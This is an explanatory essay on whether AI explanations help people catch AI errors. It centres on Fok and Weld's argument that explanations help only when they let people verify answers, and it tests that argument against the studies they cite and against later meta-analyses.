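# Do AI Explanations Help People Catch Errors Only When the Answer Can Be Checked?

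## The argument that an explanation must let a person check the answer

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence build systems that give an explanation with each answer, such as the words in a document that most influenced it, a similar past case, or a paragraph of reasoning. They hoped these explanations would help people notice wrong answers. In most experiments, however, people who saw explanations caught no more errors than people who saw only the answer, and sometimes they caught fewer. Explanations did help in a few experiments, and researchers still disagree about what made those experiments different.

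The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023; published in *AI Magazine* in 2024) that an explanation helps a person make a decision to the extent that it lets them work out whether the AI system's answer is correct. They concede that this may look self-evident, but reply that most of their field has instead pursued models that are easy to interpret and explanations that accurately describe a model's reasoning, and that few of the resulting explanations help anyone confirm an answer.

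The argument concerns AI-advised decisions, in which an AI system recommends an answer, with or without an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a typical case. Fraud analysts saw the details of an online purchase and a model's score for it, in some conditions with an explanation of the score, and then approved or declined the purchase. An analyst who approves a fraudulent purchase because the model rated it safe shows overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. A person and an AI system reach complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. If the analyst alone would judge 80 purchases in 100 correctly and the model alone 85, the two together would have to get more than 85 right.

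The most common explanation in these experiments is a feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the model. It might mark the delivery address and hour of a purchase, highlight a few words in a film review, or colour a patch of a medical scan.

### The argument, step by step

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions, judged by accuracy, error rate and speed. The claim does not cover whether people like an explanation or trust the system more after reading it. Nor does it cover other uses of explanations, such as debugging a model or auditing it for a regulator.

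They begin from what a person can do with a bare answer. The task is to say whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and the AI system answers yes. Someone who cannot check that answer may take it on trust, and then the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI system. Or the person may ignore it and solve the maze, and then the pair is exactly as accurate as the person. Neither policy beats both members of the pair. If the AI system also draws its route, the person can follow the line, accept the answer when the line holds, and spend effort only on the mazes where it runs through a wall. The pair can now beat both members, even when the AI system is the less accurate of the two. (Experimenters have run a version of this task, and it is one of the main supports for the theory.)

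Fok and Weld argue that most explanations describe how a model arrived at its answer, which seldom helps the reader confirm that the answer is right. They add that many answers would be hard to check whatever the explanation, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They therefore expect complementary performance to be rare, and they support this with a table of 29 published results.

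They also interpret the studies in which explanations seemed to help, although a person working with the AI system never did better than the AI system alone. In those studies the AI system was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to it more would raise their scores. Explanations do tend to make people defer, whether or not the AI system's answer is right. When the AI system errs more often than the person, the same deference lowers the score.

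### Slow to find, quick to check

Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to what computer scientists call a certificate. One question about a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, is whether three colours are enough to paint every point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A graph of 50 points allows 3⁵⁰ colourings, about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to try one by one. But someone given a finished colouring only has to confirm that the two ends of each line differ, which takes 100 comparisons for a graph with 100 lines. The finished colouring is a certificate that the answer is yes, and the work of checking it grows only in proportion to the number of lines.

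Three-colouring is one of the NP-complete problems, which all have this character, and Fok and Weld write that finding a solution to such a problem likely takes exponential time. That wording is now dated, because Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a central NP-complete problem, a logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables, in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Any three-colouring question can be rewritten as such a puzzle with three variables for each point. In practice, though, nobody has found a method that solves these problems nearly as quickly as a solution can be checked. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm for the same puzzle remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

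The comparison fits mazes less closely than Fok and Weld's presentation suggests. A computer can solve a maze in time proportional to the number of squares, so mazes are easy by the standards of complexity theory, but they are hard for a person who has to trace dead ends by eye. The argument requires only that checking an answer take this person less effort than solving the maze. "Verifiability" here means the degree to which an explanation lets a person verify an answer with less effort than solving the task alone would take.

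Certificates can also settle a question in only one direction, because a failed certificate does not prove that the answer is wrong. If a proposed colouring has a clash, a valid colouring may still exist, and if a proposed route runs through a wall, another route may still reach the exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verification. This limit depends on the type of explanation as much as on the task. For a maze on paper, an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit would prove that the answer is "no", and an AI system could highlight that wall instead of a route.

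### Two highlighted texts

The argument does not depend on the kind of explanation, which matters because a route and a colouring both look like unusual explanations. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two texts in which an AI system has highlighted a few words.

In one example, an AI system is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the matching words in a short biography. A reader who trusts the biography can check the answer from the highlight alone. In another, the system is asked whether a film review is positive or negative. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The system answers "positive", and its highlights supply a credible reason for that answer. The reader can't tell from the highlights that the answer is wrong and has to read the whole review to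 find out, which is the original task.

The two explanations would look different if the answers were wrong. The same biography mentions that the family moved to Munich in 1880. If the AI system had answered "Munich" and highlighted that sentence, the reader would have seen immediately that it describes a move, not a birth. If the system misjudged the review, the highlighted evidence would still look convincing, because a mixed review contains real praise and real complaints, and the system can highlight either.

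Fok and Weld identify two ways in which an explanation of the model's process misleads. The first is a plausible but wrong answer, and the review is their example. The model errs for a reason that a sensible person might also find persuasive, so the explanation reassures the reader. The second is a right answer reached for a wrong reason. A model may mark the wrong part of an image and still name the correct diagnosis, and a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even a doctor who doesn't make that mistake saves no time, because they still have to work through the case from the beginning.

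Feature attributions can sometimes expose a serious fault, as when a model trained to find lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that explanations exposing such errors have helped people in some studies, but they think these cases are rare. More often, they suggest, an explanation either confirms what the reader already believes or conflicts with it in a way the reader explains away.

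### Degrees of checking, and chance

Few real tasks are as clear-cut as a maze or as ambiguous as a mixed review, and Fok and Weld place explanations along a spectrum. At one end are tasks in which the outcome is unrelated to the information on the screen, or in which the AI system's errors are random and so can't be found by inspection. At the other end are problems that are very hard to solve but easy to verify. They argue that highlighting 90% of the route through a maze might still reduce the reader's effort enough to produce complementary performance, although the reader would have to find the rest alone. If a maze has three exits and the reader must decide which is nearest, they predict that drawing one route would not help but drawing three would. They offer no experiment to support this prediction.

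How easily an explanation lets someone check an answer also depends on the reader. To follow a route, the reader must know what counts as a legal one. To read a highlighted scan for prostate cancer, they must know where the prostate is and that dark areas can mean a tumour. A clumsy layout makes checking harder, and some people have little interest in checking anything.

Chance also limits how many errors a person can catch by checking. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI system gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Because the files were the same, the lender could not have learned from any explanation drawn from them which piece of advice would turn out wrong. The more an outcome depends on unrecorded factors, the fewer errors checking can catch.

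### Why faithfulness matters less

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers who work on explanations often treat this as the first requirement, and Fok and Weld do not deny that an invented justification seems deceptive.

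The argument draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer quickly by intuition and then justify it by slower reasoning. The justification does not match how they reached the answer, but a listener who can use it to confirm the answer has lost nothing. A clearer example is a route drawn through a maze, which proves that an exit exists however the AI system came to draw it. Conversely, a printout of all the numerical weights in a large linear model, which adds up weighted inputs to reach a score, would be a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to check a single case.

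The restriction to one decision matters because Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI system does well and badly. Someone who has learned that may catch later errors without an explanation that lets them check the answer. An analyst who works with the same model every day has much more chance to learn this than a volunteer in a half-hour experiment. Fok and Weld's argument leaves open how useful such learning is.

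### An older idea about groups

Fok and Weld trace their notion of verification to psychologists' work on a version of the same problem in groups of people. In 1980, Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos asked when a group member with the right answer persuades the others. They called the relevant property of a task its demonstrability and gave four conditions for it. The group must share a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra. The system must contain enough information for a solution. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

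Laughlin and Adamopoulos placed group tasks on a continuum from "intellective" ones, such as Sudoku, which have a demonstrably correct answer, to "judgmental" ones, which depend on taste or evaluation. On intellective tasks, one member with the correct answer is often enough for the group to get it right, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". This requires that the other members can recognise a correct solution. If an AI system takes the place of the correct member, that requirement becomes Fok and Weld's verifiability.

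They class predicting reoffending and assessing loans as judgmental tasks, which fits badly because whether a borrower repays is a fact, unlike the merit of a painting. The lender fails to meet Laughlin's second condition, which is having enough information to reach the answer at the time of deciding. The distinction matters in practice because a lender can sometimes get more information, whereas no one can look up the right answer to a question of taste.

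Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested how often people accept a right answer when they have only a good argument to go on. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. After answering, each student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no sign of how sure that person had been. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 45% of cases, and no student who had been right switched to a wrong answer.

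The second result is strong evidence that people check arguments. The first fits Fok and Weld's argument less well. A student can check the argument for five cents by adding a ball at five cents to a bat at 1.05 dollars, which gives 1.10 dollars. Anyone can do this in seconds, yet in more than half of the cases the student kept the wrong answer. Readers who are given an explanation they can check may not check it, or may not believe the result.

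Even on such tasks, both confidence and argument influence which answer people accept. Trouche and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. In those seven pairs, the less confident partner relied too much on the other, even though either could have checked the answer. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* argues that the classical notion of demonstrability is poorly suited to lasting teams whose members differ in expertise and whose tasks have many parts. Many people who receive AI advice at work are in such teams.

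### What checking is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much a check can add and how good it has to be. Let $a$ be the share of cases that the AI system gets right, and $h$ the share that the person gets right alone. If the person can tell perfectly whether each answer is correct, the person accepts the right ones and works out the rest unaided, and the pair scores

$$a + (1-a)h.$$

Fok and Weld illustrate this with two imaginary people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while their AI system is right only 10% of the time. If they could check its answers perfectly, Avery would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, and Blake would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%. The gain over working alone is $a(1-h)$, the share of cases that the AI system gets right and the person would have missed. Avery gains two percentage points and Blake gains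 five, so even a very inaccurate AI system helps both of them, and it helps the weaker one more.

Actual checks leak. Suppose that the person catches a share $d$ of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the right ones, and works out every rejected case alone. The score becomes

$$a\,[(1-r) + rh] + (1-a)\,dh.$$

The first part covers cases where the AI system is right, and the person either accepts the answer or rejects it and still succeeds with probability $h$. The second part covers cases where the AI system is wrong, and the person scores only by catching the error and then solving the problem. If the person trusts the AI system blindly, $d = r = 0$ and the score is $a$. If the person ignores it, $d = r = 1$ and the score is $h$. Whenever $d$ and $r$ are equal, the score is an average of $a$ and $h$ with weights $1-r$ and $r$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The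 person and the AI system together can therefore do better than either alone only if the person rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

Against a strong AI system that is not enough. The pair beats the AI system alone only when

$$\frac{d}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a} \cdot \frac{1-h}{h}.$$

If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, the pair beats the AI system alone only when the share of errors the person catches is more than six times the share of right answers they reject. Someone who catches half of the errors and rejects one right answer in ten has a ratio of 5, and the pair scores 89.4%, just below the AI system alone. If that person rejected only one right answer in twenty, the pair would score 91.2%. With an accurate AI system, most of the damage comes from rejecting right answers, because there are so many of them.

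Both formulas use the same figure for a person's accuracy on the cases the AI system gets wrong and on the rest. People will often be less accurate on the AI system's failures, since hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose a person and an AI system are each right 80% of the time. With perfect checking, the formula gives 96%. If the person gets only 40% of the AI system's failures right (and 90% of the other cases, which keeps the overall figure at 80%), the true score is 88%. The bat-and-ball students show the same weakness in a different way, because those who rejected the right answer had already got the puzzle wrong themselves.

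Tasks with only two options change the sum in the other direction. A person who rejects "fraud" has chosen "not fraud" and has nothing left to solve, so the score is $a(1-r) + (1-a)d$. A perfect check would then bring the pair to 100%.

In this arithmetic, the gap between $d$ and $r$ need not come from checking the answer itself. Fok and Weld make the same point when they discuss appropriate reliance on AI systems. Under the usual definition, which they call outcome-graded reliance, a person is right to accept an answer that proves correct and to reject one that proves wrong. They object that this judgment can be made only afterward and can differ between the two identical loan applications. Under this definition, Avery and Blake also get the same near-perfect score, though one ends up at 82% and the other at 55%.

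Fok and Weld's alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI system's answer only when the system can be expected to do better than the person. If the system is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. This expectation can come from different kinds of knowledge. An experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, knowing that it is unreliable there. A user who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check its all-clears more carefully. Fok and Weld accept that knowledge about the particular case can produce complementary performance without an explanation, but they claim that adding an explanation rarely improves on such knowledge unless the explanation supports verification. Anyone who thinks that explanations help in some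 other way, by making people think harder or by teaching them when the model fails, has to dispute that claim, because both sides agree that there must be a gap between $d$ and $r$.

### Checking against the input and against the world

A route drawn through a maze contains nothing that was not already in the maze. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a theorem. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of evidence and outcome occurs and who always picks the action with the best expected score. Write $X$ for the information about the case, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $Z$ for an explanation computed from those two, and let $R$ be the ideal reasoner's expected score given whatever stands in its subscript. Then

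$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds no information because it reworks what the reasoner already had, and reworking information can only preserve or lose it. If the case information includes everything the model received, the prediction adds no information either.

Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations that let a person check an answer against the input can help only because people fail to extract everything the input holds. Three-colouring is the extreme case. A valid colouring may save a person a lifetime's work, but it is of no use to a reasoner with unlimited time. Checking against the input adds no new evidence and helps only by saving effort, so it is most useful when the problem is laborious and of little use when the reader would have seen the answer anyway.

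Checking an answer against the world gives the reader new information. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, distinguishes explanations that directly inform a person about the state of the world, such as the probability that a prediction is correct, from those that work indirectly by helping the person get more out of the case at hand. The Einstein example could be either kind. If the experimenter provides the biography with the question, the highlight only saves reading time. If the reader has only the question and the AI system retrieves the biography, the passage is new evidence, and the theorem does not apply because the explanation uses information the reader did not already have.

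New evidence can raise the best score anyone could reach, but marking up the input cannot. Highlighting parts of a loan file will not show whether the borrower will repay, because the file does not record that, while a call to the borrower's employer might make the prediction less uncertain. However, the reader then depends on the source. Fok and Weld add the condition "from trusted source" to their birthplace example because a highlighted sentence in an unreliable biography confirms only that the biography contains the answer.

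## The 29 results behind the argument, and the disputed ones

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from 25 papers published between 2017 and 2023. For each result, they record the task, the kind of explanation, whether the explanation lets a person verify the AI system's answer, and whether the person and AI system together reached complementary performance. They judge that five of the explanations allow verification, and all five of those results show complementary performance. They judge that the other 24 do not, and 21 of those results show no complementary performance.

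The remaining three results are ambiguous because the explanation may have contributed nothing. People who saw the explanation did better than people working alone and better than the AI system alone, but so did people who saw only the answer and a confidence score.

| Task | Results | Explanation | Allows verification? | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and advice from records: reoffending (3), income (3), pretrial detention, lending, fraud, share prices, apartment prices, forest cover, sepsis treatment | 13 | Feature attribution (12), written rationale (1) | No | No |
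| Judging a short text: fake reviews (2), toxic comments, review sentiment | 4 | Feature attribution | No | No (3), ambiguous (1) |
| Recognising images | 3 | Heatmap (1), heatmap or similar examples (1), similar examples (1) | No | No (2), ambiguous (1) |
| Fat content of food, kitchen rules | 2 | Feature attribution | No | No |
| Logic questions | 1 | Written rationale | No | Ambiguous |
| Questions about a long story, with arguments to read | 1 | Written rationale | No | No |
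| Questions about a long story, with a chat assistant | 1 | Interactive rationale | Yes | Yes |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 1 | Interactive rationale | Yes | Yes |
| Trivia and encyclopaedia questions | 2 | Written rationale | Yes | Yes |
| Mazes | 1 | Highlighted path | Yes | Yes |

### How much the pattern proves

The five results coded "yes" are the same five that were successes. If someone assigned five "yes" codes at random among these 29 results, the chance of that match would be 1 in 118,755. If the three ambiguous results also count as successes, the chance that all five codes would land among the eight is about 1 in 2,100.

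Those odds would be meaningful if the coders had not known the outcomes. But Fok and Weld coded published results themselves, and they describe no coding rule and no second coder. Both also co-wrote the paper, led by Gagan Bansal, that supplies two of the three ambiguous results. Nothing suggests bad faith, but whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement, and knowing that an explanation worked makes it easier to see how it could have let people check the answer.

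The explanations that Fok and Weld call verifiable also differ in type from those they call unverifiable. Of the 24 unverifiable ones, 20 are wholly or partly feature attributions, counting heatmaps, while none of the five verifiable ones is. The table therefore fits about as well with the claim that marking influential inputs does not help people but a written reason or a drawn solution sometimes does. The tasks differ too. Thirteen of the 24 ask for a prediction or a recommendation from a record of facts, where chance limits how many errors anyone could catch, and none of the successes does. Participants also vary, from clinicians judging sepsis treatments to online workers reading stories.

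Written rationales offer the fairest comparison because they are the only kind of explanation with both verifiable and unverifiable examples. Of the seven results, the four that Fok and Weld call verifiable all succeeded. Among the other three, the rationales for share prices and story questions did not help, and those for logic questions gave an ambiguous result. With so few results, the argument depends heavily on whether each one is coded correctly. The yes-or-no coding is also crude, since Fok and Weld themselves see verifiability as a matter of degree.

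### Matched regions in photographs of birds

One of the ambiguous results comes from image recognition. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built classifiers that label a photograph by comparing it with photographs that already have labels. The classifiers first find the 50 labelled photographs that look most like the new one overall. They then divide each image into a grid of 49 patches, pair patches of the new photograph with patches of each of the 50, and rank the 50 again by their five best pairs. They choose the most common label among the top 20.

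Comparing images patch by patch avoids some mistakes. A classifier that compared whole images labelled an ibex as a parachute, because parachute photographs also tend to contain clouds and blue sky. The classifier that paired patches matched parts of the animal and labelled it correctly.

The explanation consists of up to five labelled photographs from the class the classifier chose, with the paired patches outlined. It is faithful because the classifier ranked the photographs by these pairs.

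Nguyen and colleagues then asked about 700 paid volunteers whether the classifier's labels were correct. Some judged photographs of everyday objects and animals, and others judged birds from a collection of 200 species. Each person judged 30 photographs, and about 60 people saw each kind of explanation. The experimenters drew equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs. Before judging each bird, everyone saw six sample photographs of the species the classifier had named, so even people who got no explanation could compare the bird with examples.

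The results for birds are below. Nguyen and colleagues report the overall scores and most of the rates, and the other rates can be calculated from those. The last column shows the calculated score people would get if the classifier were right 85% of the time, roughly these classifiers' accuracy on the full set of bird photographs.

| What people saw with the label | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Score with half the labels wrong | Score if 85% of labels were right |
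|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Similar photographs, compared as wholes | 33.2% | 96.3% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| Matched regions, first method | 50.3% | 84.9% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Matched regions, second method | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% | 81.1% |

Matched regions helped people catch wrong labels, and much of the gain came from the outlines. When other volunteers saw the same photographs without outlines, the scores fell to 64.1% for the first method and 65.7% for the second. People who saw whole-image neighbours were worse at catching errors than people who saw no explanation. In one case, both kinds of classifier mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All three people who saw matched regions rejected the label, while all four who saw whole-image neighbours accepted it.

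But matched regions also made people reject more right labels. That trade was worthwhile in the experiment because half of the labels were wrong. If people kept rejecting at these rates, matched regions of the second kind would give higher accuracy than no explanation only if the classifier were right less than about 76% of the time. With a classifier that was right 85% of the time, accepting every label would score 85%, and only the people who saw whole-image neighbours would do better, largely because they hardly ever rejected a right label. People might well reject less often if they met fewer errors, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it does show that the explanation that best exposes errors in an experiment can still lower accuracy in use.

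On everyday images, the explanations did not help even when half of the labels were wrong. People who saw only a confidence score judged 81.6% of the labels correctly, while the groups that saw explanations judged 75.8% to 78.9% correctly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the classes are familiar. Someone who can recognise a toaster needs no help checking the label "toaster". However, the groups judged different images labelled by different classifiers, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

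The paper's claim of complementary performance rests instead on a division of labour, in which the classifier labelled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. With matched regions of the second kind, the classifier handled 87% of the bird photographs, and the combination scored 86.25%, against 85.48% for the classifier alone. The combination without explanations scored 87.45%, against 87.38% for its classifier alone. On everyday images, the combination without explanations was again the most accurate, at 88.63%. Fok and Weld are right to call the outcome ambiguous, because the gain came from dividing the photographs by confidence.

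Their other code for this study, that the explanation does not allow verification, is harder to defend. Someone who compares the belly of an unknown bird with the bellies of labelled birds is checking the answer against evidence. The labelled photographs also give a novice new information about the species. However, the check can only rule a label out, when the mismatch is clear. A good match can't show that the label is right, because the explanation includes no photographs of rival species. The errors that people missed fit this reading. When the second method's classifier called great grey shrikes loggerhead shrikes, people accepted the label 20 times, more often than for any other mix-up by that classifier.

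Some volunteers may also have rejected labels because the outlines fell on an uninformative patch of background, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect made them lose confidence. Those volunteers would have been judging the classifier's method instead of its answer, and the experiment can't separate the two. Fok and Weld cite the study in their text as one where explanations helped by revealing the model's errors. Their table lists it as a study of nearest neighbours, although people were worst at catching errors when given the plain nearest-neighbour explanation.

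### The same stories under two different codes

Two other results in the table concern questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments for two competing answers help a reader who has no time to read the whole text. Fok and Weld code this result as unverifiable and unsuccessful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people a chat assistant to question, and Fok and Weld code that result as verifiable and successful. Both teams took their stories from QuALITY, a collection made up mostly of science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with multiple-choice questions.

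Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers, who read each story and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some had only the story, some had the story and the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the reader to its place in the story.

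The experimenters divided the questions into three groups by how they had picked the wrong answer. In each group, readers with quotations were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than readers with only the story, but adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Readers with quotations were also faster, taking a median of 54 seconds compared with 69 for readers with only the story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a sequel by the same team, added a second round in which each side answered the other, and readers still did no better than without the arguments.

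This study supports Fok and Weld's argument more than their table suggests. The table gives the whole study a single "no", but the part of the explanation that readers could check against the story improved their answers, while the part they had to take on trust did not. The study also fits the table poorly because people wrote the explanations and no AI system recommended an answer. There was therefore no AI accuracy for reader and AI together to beat, and the task was not an AI-advised decision under Fok and Weld's definition.

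Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes per story, during which they could scroll through the text and question a language model freely. Many asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked for it in the story. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. Participants working alone answered 48.6% of the questions correctly. The model alone answered 59.2% correctly, or 66.9% with its best prompting, and participants using the model answered 76.8% correctly.

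Readers in both experiments could therefore compare quotations with the text, and those of Parrish and colleagues could do it with one click. But a genuine quotation proved more for some questions than for others. One question in Parrish and colleagues' experiment asks what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. The right answer is that he did not realise people would treat him as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The writer defending the wrong answer, about a banquet where he received a gold watch, quoted real lines in which he wants little money and would have preferred a more practical gift. A reader could confirm that every quotation was in the story and still choose wrongly. Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed the same difference. They found the model more useful for factual questions than for questions of interpretation, on which it was more likely to invent things.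 Both experiments therefore included some questions whose answers were easier to verify than others.

There are also reasons to be cautious about counting the chat assistant as a success for explanations. The table lists three results as ambiguous because people did just as well with only the answer and a confidence score. Bowman and colleagues had no such comparison group, so their result could not be classed as ambiguous for that reason. On each task, they excluded one of the five participants, who was far more accurate alone than the others and beat the model's best score. They acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, but this seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of their questions to the second.

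The same team ran a second task in which participants answered exam questions on many subjects with no text to consult, so the result is harder to explain by checking against a source. People alone and the model alone each scored 57.2%, the best prompting raised the model to 65.6%, and people with the model reached 75.4%. People working with the model did this partly by asking it about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looking for contradictions. They also learned to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Checking for consistency only weakly verifies an answer, and knowing where a model tends to fail doesn't verify a particular answer at all. Some participants still accepted false claims that sounded confident, because they had no way to check them.

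The table's other interactive result comes from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which studied people working with language models on five tasks, including question answering and crosswords. So in two of the five successes, people could ask a model whatever they wanted, while in nearly all the failures they read a fixed explanation.

### An exception that Fok and Weld left out

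Fok and Weld concede that explanations sometimes help by exposing an unreliable model, and they cite two studies for this. One is the study of matched regions. The other, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), is not in the table.

Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they made two kinds of prediction with an AI system's help. The system's explanations were either feature attributions or similar past examples. The feature attributions did not improve decisions and increased overreliance. The examples led to better decisions than the feature attributions did and helped people and the AI system reach complementary performance.

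From what the participants said, Chen and colleagues identified intuitions about the likely outcome, about which features matter, and about the limits of the AI system. Examples can engage intuitions about the system's limits in a way that highlighted features do not. If an AI system justifies its prediction with past cases that look nothing like the present one, a reader has grounds to doubt it without knowing the right answer. That reader has not verified anything in Fok and Weld's sense, but has learned that the AI system's advice in this case is poorly supported.

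The general pattern holds after all of these corrections. If the bird photographs and the story arguments move to the verifiable group, and Chen and colleagues' result joins the unverifiable group as a success, complementary performance appears in five of seven verifiable results and one of 23 others. The claim becomes weaker, since some explanations that people can check fail and at least one that they can't check succeeds. Recoding also doesn't remove the larger problem that the verifiable explanations and the others come from different tasks.

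### Averages over hundreds of comparisons

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, far more results than Fok and Weld collected. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments tested several conditions or measured several outcomes. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI system.

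Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an AI system did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations from the AI nor reports of its confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

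That null result fits Fok and Weld's view that most explanations are unverifiable, in which case the average effect of adding one should be close to zero. The same result would be expected if most explanations carry little information, or if most readers ignore them. The analysis does not distinguish between these possibilities because it records only whether there was an explanation, so it groups a highlighted word with a quoted source.

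It did matter whether people or the AI system were better at the task alone. When people were better, working with the AI system improved on their own performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, people working with it did worse than the system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI system, which is less than the system's own 73%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

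This could also explain Fok and Weld's table, since studies in which people are weaker than the AI system should mostly fail whatever the explanation. It does not explain all of the successes. On the stories that Bowman and colleagues used, the model did much better than people working alone, but people with the model still beat the model alone by about ten points.

Many of these experiments predate generative AI, whose explanations are usually written in prose. The same three researchers have since built an automated successor, in which AI agents find papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new work appears. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes its October 2026 run, which covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons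 that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

AI explanations are now associated with a larger gain over people working alone ($p = 0.002$). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because they did not correct for the number of factors they tested and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They report no such association for complementary performance. The larger gain may also come from people deferring to stronger AI systems, as Fok and Weld argued about earlier studies.

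## A highlighted path through a maze

The maze entry in Fok and Weld's table comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five experiments with 731 online workers. The experiments kept the task the same and changed how hard the answer was to check.

Each worker saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit, using answers the researchers had scripted. It was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests, so workers had no obvious reason to favour either its judgement or their own. With four exits, someone guessing at random agrees with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question, which makes overreliance easier to measure.

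Some workers saw only the exit the AI system suggested, and others also saw a route to it. The route was legal when the suggested exit was right and ran through a wall when the exit was wrong. The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested them on six people, then kept only the small mazes that all six solved and the larger ones that at least one got wrong. Workers practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI system, before doing the test mazes without feedback. Nobody told them how accurate the system was.

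### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh effort against reward, perhaps without noticing, when they choose between relying on an AI system and engaging with the task, either by solving the problem alone or by verifying the AI's suggestion. On this view, overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They argue that in most earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to engage.

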